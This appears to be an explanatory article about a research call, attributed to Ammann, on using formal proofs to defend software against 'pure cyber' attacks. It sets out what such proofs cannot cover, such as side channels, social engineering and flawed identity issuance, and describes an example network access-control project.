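Ammann argues in the call that defenders can gain the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending bits through wires. An attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes the system do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof confines the system to its specified behaviour for every possible input, no such input exists.

Nobody could write such a proof for everything that might enter a warehouse. The inputs to a program are all strings of bits, so an engineer can cover them all without listing them, but a forklift, a dog and a burst pipe have no such common form. A red team can also attack a copy of the software thousands of times without hurting anyone, and restore it to exactly the same state after each attempt.

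However, the processor manuals that engineers rely on are imperfect models. According to the call, they often describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, with ambiguities that emerge when two implementations disagree. Processors can also leak information through physical side effects, such as how long a calculation takes.

The call's definition of pure cyber attacks excludes attacks that trick people, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with the supply chain or measure physical side effects. The call estimates that pure cyber attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so other defences would have to prevent most of the damage even if the proofs were perfect.

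One of the call's example projects would verify the software that decides which devices can connect to each other on a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can reach the resources that the network's policy allows, including after an administrator changes or revokes their access. But it would assume that the process for issuing identities works correctly. If a thief tricked an employee into registering the thief's laptop, the verified software would let that laptop connect.
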